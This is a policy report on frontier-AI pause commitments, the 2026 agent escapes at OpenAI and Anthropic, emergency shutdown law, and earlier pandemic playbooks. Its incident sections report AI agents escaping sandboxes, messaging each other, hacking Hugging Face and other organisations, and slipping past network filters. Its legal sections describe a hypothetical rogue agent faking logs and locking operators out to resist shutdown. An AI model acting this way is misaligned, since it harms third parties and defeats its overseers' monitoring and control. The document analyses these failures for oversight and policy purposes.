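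On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

Anthropic did much of what the threshold required without agreeing that the model had reached it. In 2025, its doubts about weapons had been enough to activate the safeguards, but in 2026 it judged that the model fell short despite its growing doubts about AI research. The report reduced the practical difference, but an outsider could not have predicted from the first case how Anthropic would handle the second.

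### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready, and replaced it with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports covering all its deployed models.

Anthropic had other reasons for the change besides the difficulty of interpreting test results. Some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models, particularly against theft by a state, seemed impossible for one company to build without government help. Anthropic also reasoned that if it stopped while its competitors continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development. Karnofsky, who had joined the company after writing his 2024 paper, defended the change. He thought the commitments had worked well when they pushed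 Anthropic to build things it could build, as in 2025, but that a promise to stop unilaterally did not suit a race in which nobody else had to stop.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promise. It had won credit for saying it would pause, and it withdrew the commitment when keeping it might soon have become expensive. Other companies could conclude that they can make such a promise without having to keep it.

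One reply to the charge of bad faith is that Anthropic's earlier policy already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. That weakens the charge. But competitors were always likely to be close behind, so the original promise was also weaker than many people thought.

The better argument for the change is that staff may report test results more frankly if those results no longer threaten the business. A company that must stop when it finds a danger has a strong reason not to find one. The drawback is that a frank report of serious danger no longer triggers any specific action. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but Anthropic had always been free to do so, and the clarification does not commit it to pausing.

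Anthropic did add some outside checks. Since version 3.2, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Employees also have more ways to report suspected violations. These changes make it harder for Anthropic to hide a risk, but they don't specify what it must do about one.

### The Hugging Face breach

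OpenAI's breach in the summer of 2026 didn't meet any of the company's capability thresholds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the source for the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and security staff open an incident |
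| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the system, and agents get out again |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed credentials and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The alert that led to a proper response came 54 days after the agents' first internet access. People had noticed problems well before that. One team saw agents sending messages and reaching the internet in late May, but a different team handled the outage in July, and the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant the messages were. They removed the agents' access, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume.

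The model mainly responsible was for internal research only and was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, so it treated this kind of model and this stage of work as comparatively safe. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they didn't cover these tests. The agents also ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products so that staff could see what the agents could do.

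OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged security staff more than a day before the break-in, leaving plenty of time to stop the tests. But the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well they would catch something new.

### The August pause and Astra

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. It also locked away the weights of the model responsible.

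On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. The agents' bad habits had grown during this stage. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

Meanwhile, in early August, OpenAI was testing Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests and advice from experts, staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, which was enough to meet one of the company's thresholds. OpenAI announced this the next day. It brought in stricter controls, extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new standard.

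According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the slowdown. Whether OpenAI fully complied depends on how one reads the framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It listed its new controls on 7 August, so it could argue that it had met this condition and that the halt had ended almost immediately. On that reading the promise would achieve little, because OpenAI could end a halt just by listing safeguards. OpenAI went further than that and kept work paused until the controls were in place, but it never halted all development of Astra because of the threshold.

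Confirming the result took until 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, staff built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-supervised tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Astra became the first model OpenAI designated as Critical.

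In the same announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards were good enough for release. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account checks to catch those. Staff also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking nearby systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, which is encouraging unless Astra recognised that it was being tested.

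OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it publicly confirmed the Critical rating. The framework does not forbid this if the safeguards are ready, but outsiders learned how dangerous the model was only after training had resumed.

The threshold did change who could use Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that at first only a small group, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would have access to its full hacking abilities. But the article attributes the weeks-long delay in Astra's release to the pause after the Hugging Face breach. Both causes applied in the same month, so it's hard to know how much the threshold alone would have slowed OpenAI.

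### The 30-minute rule and its first failure

In August, OpenAI also set its most precise trigger, a rule to pause an activity unless staff can clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. The rule does not depend on anyone's estimate of how capable a model is. The alert itself may take up to 30 minutes (Fortune, 2026), so the longest wait from detection to pause is about an hour. That would have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face.

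The rule's effectiveness depends on the monitoring, which relies partly on what a model writes while it reasons. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this written reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. OpenAI tries not to train its models in ways that would teach them to disguise their reasoning.

On 20 September an internal research model that should have been offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

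Detection time had fallen from weeks to minutes since May, but this time the failure was in carrying out the response. The 30-minute rule was meant for alerts such as an escape to the internet, yet the run continued for about five times that long after a person had seen the alert. It could have been stopped manually much earlier. A sensible addition would be a second alarm that sounds if a run is still active a few minutes after the order to stop it.

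OpenAI says its second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, although it announced the pause only on 25 September. This pause was broader than the two-week one in the summer, covering training, testing and tool use by the company's most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model that had escaped and planned to start again with better alignment methods. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

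Restarting training now requires more documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare, but OpenAI concedes that AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous. September also raises the question of how often staff test the automatic stop and the 35-second halt that OpenAI described in November.

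### Anthropic's research threshold

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause training in August as OpenAI had, maintaining that its safeguards prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it could keep training its most capable models as long as the measures in the report held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By late September, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Similar incidents had led OpenAI, but not Anthropic, to stop training, and neither company had a published rule for how serious an escape must be before training stops.

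In November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

METR's independent assessment that month found more current speed-up than this wording might suggest. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

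Anthropic's threshold also requires a doubling, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR measured well-specified tasks, on which AI has advanced fastest, while the threshold covers capabilities as a whole. The baselines differ too. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was already faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, a doubling from that later rate is a larger speed-up than the threshold requires. METR's estimate therefore suggests that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold on some kinds of work, but doesn't prove that it had done so overall.

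Anthropic deserves some credit for acting on a forecast, because a company that waits for clear evidence of a doubling will get it late, when research is moving fastest. But early notice is useful only if it leads to action. The 2023 policy would have required a company without the safeguards for this threshold to stop, while under version 3.0 Anthropic could declare the threshold met and keep training.

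### Why some triggers led to action

OpenAI's broadest pauses followed models' actions rather than test scores. When an agent breaks into another company, nobody can argue that the threshold was misplaced or the test unfair. The breach also gave OpenAI more reason to pause, because senators opened an investigation and the company had to answer to the victims. However, these pauses came after harm had occurred, or after an escape that could have caused it.

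Capability thresholds worked best when the safeguards were nearly ready and not too burdensome. Anthropic could meet its 2025 commitment and still release its model on schedule. OpenAI needed several weeks of engineering for Astra and restricted access to the model, but it kept the product. No developer has yet stopped a major training programme for long solely because of a capability threshold, and Anthropic changed its policy when it faced that prospect.

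A company's incentives make this fairly predictable. Suppose a pause costs a developer $500 million and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the chance must be above 5% for the pause to be worthwhile to the developer. At a 2% chance, the pause would benefit society but lose the developer money. Competition further weakens the incentive to pause, because customers may switch to a rival in the meantime, and the danger will remain if the rival builds the same model.

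A joint pause would ease the competitive problem. Developers have signed a letter on "pacing" the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. But TechSpot reported that their agreement helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, so companies that want to pause together may need a government to permit or order it.

The wording of a trigger also matters. In both the 2025 activation and the first announcement about Astra, the company acted because it couldn't rule out the danger. This standard puts the burden of proof in the right place, and a poor test leads to more caution. It works less well once models are so capable that no test can rule out the danger. Every new model then sets off the trigger, and the company has to choose between permanent safeguards and a new threshold. Permanent safeguards are tolerable if they consist of monitoring and filters, but if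 the required response is a pause, the company will be under great pressure to reinterpret the evidence.

In all of these cases, the developer chose the threshold, ran the decisive tests and judged its own safeguards. A committee of the OpenAI board oversees the leadership's decisions on safeguards, but the committee is part of the company. Outside testers can add evidence but can't stop a training run. The developer can also rewrite the commitment shortly before it applies, as Anthropic did with its security standard in 2025. Companies could make such changes harder by putting stricter rules into effect immediately and looser ones only after six months. A developer would then have to weaken a commitment before knowing whether its next model would trigger it.

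## Emergency powers in law and proposed orders to shut down AI models

When a developer won't stop a dangerous model, a government can force the developer to stop it, but only if the law allows. A standing authority is a legal power that exists before the crisis. It has five parts: the condition that triggers it, the person who declares that condition met, the actions it allows, how long they last, and who can end them.

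A loosely worded condition lets an official respond to a danger nobody foresaw, but it also lets the official act on a pretext. Legislators can reduce that risk with a short time limit or an outside check. The main American emergency laws mostly combine loose conditions with weak limits.

### What existing laws could reach

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president activate emergency powers in other laws. The president declares an emergency, which the act doesn't define, and names the statutes that contain those powers. The declaration lasts a year, and the president can renew it without limit. Congress can end it early only by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

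| Law | Condition | Who declares it | What it could reach in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | A national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | President | Dealings with foreign AI companies or customers |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | A need of national defence, broadly defined | President | Priority access to computing power, reports from developers |
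| Communications Act, section 706 (US, 1934) | For wired networks, war or a threat of war | President | Network links, perhaps those of a data centre |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | A threat of serious damage that existing law can't deal with in time | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Almost anything inside the UK |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU, 2024) | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market |

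Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president could forbid Americans to use a foreign model or stop a foreign company from renting American computers. The act is poorly suited to restricting an American company that serves American customers. It also exempts informational materials and personal communications, and in 2020 two federal judges relied on those exemptions when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A chatbot's answers might qualify for the same exemptions.

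The Defense Production Act exists mainly to get things made. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. In an AI emergency, the government could use it to give defenders priority access to computing power, but the act contains no obvious power to shut down a model.

Section 706 lets the president close wired communication facilities, and Congress wrote it with telegraphs and telephones in mind. A lawyer could argue that the cables into a data centre count as such facilities, but no court has ruled on the question. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, has warned that a president might use the section to shut down much of the internet.

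Britain's Civil Contingencies Act is the broadest of these laws. Emergency regulations under it can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could, if the measure is urgent and proportionate. Ministers have never used this power, even during COVID-19. They could use it to close data centres in the UK, but not those abroad.

The EU's power is the only one in the table written for AI. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers models on the market, so a model that a company uses only in its own research would probably fall outside it. (Ordinary law can stop a service too, as when Italy's data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023.)

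None of the American laws in the table plainly allows an official to make an American developer switch off a model that Americans are using, but in June 2026 the US government used a different law to do this.

### The export order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

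Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which worried the government. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, officials can privately tell a company that it needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately. They had often done this for sales of chip technology to China, but never for the use of an AI model.

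It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law didn't already cover it. Rozenshtein says dangerous answers might count as controlled technology, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter named the two models, not individual answers.

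The order shows how quickly officials can obtain authority if they are willing to stretch a law. The drawback is weak accountability. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had, and Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the court review that other agencies' decisions face.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

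Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the law would cover a company that meets three tests:

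- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud prices.
- It offers that technology to others through an online service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

CISA would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year. As drafted, they leave out developers that only publish their weights for download. They also leave out well-funded laboratories with few sales, because they rely on revenue, which is easy to check but a poor measure of danger.

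Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill would only oblige CISA to consider requiring more graduated responses, including slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these could matter most to a hospital.

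Homeland Security could issue an order once it determined that one of these events had occurred:

- **Resisting shutdown:** someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- **Serious harm:** the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- **Concealment:** the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
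- **Loss of control:** the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

The secretary of homeland security must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither has a veto. The action must be proportionate to the incident. The company then has to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department verifies compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data.

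The fine for ignoring an order is up to $20 million a day, and the fine for other violations is up to $2 million. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so it might find disobedience cheaper than a full shutdown. The attorney general could go to court to force it to comply, which is probably the more serious threat.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, which would stay in force during the review. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill doesn't set an end date for orders or a deadline for the court to rule.

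It also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so a department relying on these reports might not learn of a breach like the one at Hugging Face until two weeks after it ended.

The bill had not become law by 23 November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Whether the bill fits its own examples

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic. As worded, the bill might not cover either case.

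OpenAI could argue that its agents were undergoing structured testing, which the bill exempts. The government could reply that the agents had left the test environment. The bill doesn't define "structured testing", so lawyers would be arguing about the exemption during the incident.

In Anthropic's case, the worry was that people could get around a model's safeguards. Nobody had died, and the model hadn't resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The bill allows an order only after a listed event "has occurred", so a serious weakness that nobody has yet exploited would probably not justify one.

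Other parts of the trigger are very broad. A model that fakes a test result to finish a coding task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the trigger sets no minimum level of harm for concealment. The proportionality requirement should stop an official from shutting down a whole model over a faked test, but the same official decides what is proportionate.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what the order would shut off, and when it is justified. The bill is fairly clear about who, since it names the official and the people to consult. It is less clear about what an order would shut off, because the same model may run thousands of unrelated services and the bill leaves the details to CISA. Its main weakness is in defining when a shutdown is justified, for the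 reasons above.

Three months earlier, the sponsors had argued that nothing currently requires developers to keep a working off switch, that a graduated framework would match the response to the incident's severity, and that the government needs a "clear authority and process". Rozenshtein, who doubted the June order, also wants Congress to set standards and a process.

The sponsors' bill compares well with the June export letter. It lists conditions, requires proportionate action and provides a route to court, while the letter did little of this. But the bill's trigger should be rewritten to cover an imminent risk of serious harm, require more than trivial concealment, and apply once a system has escaped from a test.

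### The off switch as a weakness

O'Grady (2026) warns in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that a compulsory off switch is a backdoor that would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper chip was a 1990s encryption device for telephones, and the US government would have held spare keys to it. A researcher found a flaw in the chip, few people bought it, and the government abandoned the plan.

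The comparison is only partly fair. Under the bill, the company would control the switch and the government would have no direct access to it. Developers can already turn off the models they host, as Anthropic did within hours in June, so the law would add little risk for those models. The danger would be greater if CISA required switches inside equipment that other people run. An MP told a House of Commons debate that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, and that these could have disabled their public transport.

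A switch may also fail when a government needs it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The bill's rules could reduce this risk by requiring shutdown controls to be tested and kept on separate systems.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but did not back the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

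### Britain's proposed power over data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a similar power as an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists eleven MPs as co-sponsors, including two Conservatives. The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June 2026, four days after the American order, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it. Three peers then tabled a revised version, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) papers of 26 August.

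The amendment would not create the power directly. It would allow ministers to write regulations that let the secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in wide use. The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important network or computer system.
- An AI system caused this or contributed to it.
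- The compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is better than the American one because it requires a serious danger but lets the minister act before anyone dies, and it applies whether the AI acted alone or a person was directing it. But it would not cover dangers without a compromised system, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

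Much of the amendment concerns preparation. Data centres and AI companies would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up secure channels to the government, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Anyone who failed to meet these duties could face up to two years in prison.

Under the Civil Contingencies Act, ministers could probably already close a data centre in a severe enough emergency, but its staff would not have practised shutting it down. The amendment's main benefit would therefore be a faster and safer shutdown. Parliament could require the equipment and exercises for this even if it rejected the new power.

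The legal checks need work. The secretary of state would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but neither House would have to approve the order. The draft gives companies a right to apply to the High Court over officials entering and turning systems off to enforce the rules, but not over the original shutdown order, which a company would have to challenge through ordinary judicial review. When the peers inserted the prison terms, the numbering changed, so the duty to tell a company about its right to go to court now refers to the sentencing rules by mistake. A committee could easily correct this, but it would be much harder to deal with in an emergency.

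The peers tabled their version for a Lords committee that doesn't hold votes, so it could pass there only if nobody objected. In October the government tabled its own clause. It would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October, apparently the same one, as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring.

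Another government amendment, which could matter as much in practice, would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a named supplier's products if these create a risk to national security. Ministers could then tell hospitals and power companies to disconnect from a model that runs in America, even though Britain can't switch off the model itself.

That would protect them from a dangerous model, but they would still lose the service. The MP who chairs the Commons technology committee cited the June order as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British public services. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) also reports a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology.

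### Orders that nobody can carry out in time

Neither the American bill nor the British amendment deals fully with a model that its developer no longer controls. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials couldn't stop such a system both quickly and lawfully by cutting off its electricity.

In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model and adapts it for commercial hacking. The resulting agent runs on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong. The model's original developer cannot turn the agent off.

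| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or user company | The AI hides its activity |
| Cut its network access and passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run elsewhere |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Force networks to disconnect it | Internet companies | Officials miss one connection |
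| Cut the electricity | Power company or government | Backup power keeps it running |

Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the more realistic route if private companies won't act. They add that none of this would help much against an agent that can move to new computers faster than officials can find it.

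The AI Kill Switch Act would do little in this example. The firm running the agent probably earns less than $500 million from AI, so the bill wouldn't cover it, and an order to the developer wouldn't reach the rented machines. An order to the data centre would, and the British amendment is stronger on this point. An American law could also cover anyone who hosts a dangerous system, whatever their revenue, at least for a short emergency order.

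### Political misuse and emergencies that never end

Governments find emergency powers attractive for reasons unrelated to emergencies. The Brennan Center has counted more than 130 statutory powers that a president can gain by declaring a national emergency. More than 40 declarations were in force in 2025, and presidents had kept renewing the oldest, which was declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis. The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress ignored this duty for most of the act's history.

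An order against an AI model could last a long time, because no clear event marks the end of the danger. The model's weights still exist, and someone may always find another way around its safeguards. Officials may also be afraid to lift the order, as with the long evacuations after Fukushima.

The June order also raised suspicions of political motives. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the security concern was false. But without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order was justified or vindictive, and Anthropic's customers couldn't predict whether the government would issue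 another.

The shutdown also hurt people who were using the models for defence, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. Security staff may rely on the same AI model as the attackers, whereas closing a dangerous factory rarely takes away the tools of people dealing with the danger. An order should therefore be able to exempt verified defenders.

The Supreme Court has recently limited how broadly presidents can use emergency laws. In 2023 it rejected President Biden's use of one to cancel student debt. In February 2026 it ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. Judges who read those laws narrowly may also doubt that a law about telegraphs or exports covers AI models. That strengthens the case for a statute written specifically for AI emergencies, even among people who want the government to have less power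 over AI.

But the tariffs had been in force for about a year before the court struck them down. A developer that won its case a year after a shutdown would gain little, because its model would be obsolete by then.

### Expiry dates, courts and legislatures

| Power | Time limit | Courts | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | One year, renewable without limit | Can reject a particular use | Can end it, subject to a veto |
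| US export letter | None | Very limited review | No role |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | 30 days, then new regulations | Judicial review | Both Houses must approve within 7 days |
| EU AI Act | None | EU Court of Justice | No role |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Appeals court, with no deadline | Receives a report |
| UK amendment | None | High Court, for enforcement | Receives a report and may debate it |

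These safeguards can all apply after the model is shut down, so none of them has to delay the first order. But the newer, AI-specific powers have weaker time limits than a British law from 2004.

An expiry date is probably the most valuable safeguard, since it ends the order unless someone makes a new case for it. It also lets officials act on weaker evidence initially. Suppose a shutdown costs a model's users $100 million a day and would prevent a $10 billion disaster. By the cost-loss rule, an 18-day order is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 18%, while a three-day order is worthwhile above 3%, provided that investigators can determine in three days whether the model is dangerous. If they find evidence that it is, the government can use it to justify an extension.

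Someone other than the official who gave the order should decide whether to extend it. Legislative approval has the most democratic legitimacy, but a British government normally has a majority in the Commons and would usually win the vote, while Congress often can't agree within a week. Some of the evidence may also be too dangerous to show to hundreds of politicians. A judge can examine it in private and decide within days, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security and would need independent technical advice.

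A sensible law might let an official shut down a model for 72 hours, require a judge's approval for up to 30 days more, and require a vote for anything longer. It would require renewal every few weeks partly to make extending a shutdown inconvenient for the government.

The order should also state what the developer has to do to bring the model back into service. After the June letter, Just Security called on the Commerce Department to publish the steps that would resolve its concern. Without this list, a developer can only guess what would satisfy the government, and officials can keep adding demands.

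## Pandemic playbooks written before COVID-19

In 2019 the United States and Britain both had pandemic plans, and they placed first and second in the best-known international ranking of preparedness. When COVID-19 arrived, officials in Washington didn't follow the White House's own playbook, and ministers in London abandoned their national strategy. South Korea and Taiwan did much better in the first year, using arrangements they had made after earlier outbreaks.

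### The American playbook of 2016

The National Security Council (NSC) coordinates security policy for the president. Its staff wrote a 69-page guide during 2016 because governments had fumbled the early response to Ebola two years before, according to Diamond and Toosi (2020), in *Trump team failed to follow NSC’s pandemic playbook*. The National Security Council's *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016) has one part for outbreaks abroad and another for outbreaks that threaten the US itself. Each part divides an outbreak into stages and lists the questions, decisions and responsible agencies for each stage. The domestic part works roughly like this:

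| Stage | What starts it | Some of the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Elevated threat | One human case, anywhere, of a disease that could cause a pandemic | Whether to develop or buy medical supplies, who should speak to the public |
| Credible threat | Several confirmed cases anywhere, or a significant chance of a public health emergency | Whether to declare an emergency or restrict travel, where to find money |
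| Start of the federal response | Sustained spread between people anywhere, or a declared emergency | Whether to send testing teams, how to protect workers |
| Later response | Rising US cases, overstretched hospitals or requests from states | Whether to open the national stockpile or make companies put government orders first |

These triggers come early in an outbreak. The playbook lists SARS and "other novel corona viruses" among the diseases of concern, so the outbreak in Wuhan, China, had met the first two triggers by mid-January 2020 and the third by the end of the month.

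At the credible threat stage, officials should ask how fast the disease is spreading, how much they trust the case count, and whether testing is keeping up. Most of these questions go to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The FBI handles the criminal investigation if someone may have released the disease deliberately. Decisions go from committees of officials to deputy department heads, then department heads, then the president.

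The playbook's triggers only start discussions, and nobody had a duty to hold them. The playbook describes itself as a "proposed guide" and leaves officials to set important thresholds later. If health workers have enough protective equipment, officials are supposed to ask what would signal that it is running out, and if they decide against declaring an emergency, they are supposed to ask what would change their minds. A fixed threshold, such as 60 days' supply of masks, would have let warehouse staff raise the alarm without waiting for a meeting.

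### Why officials set it aside

The government would have gathered masks and gloves at least two months earlier if it had followed the playbook, according to Axios' *Road not taken* (2020).

The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'* reports that officials briefed the administration on the playbook in 2017 and that the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, was enthusiastic about it. The next year John Bolton, the national security adviser, pushed Bossert out and disbanded the NSC directorate that kept the playbook. Tim Morrison, who ran the office that took over the work, later said that Bolton had merged the directorate with related ones and kept its expertise. Even so, no office seems to have been clearly responsible for the playbook afterward.

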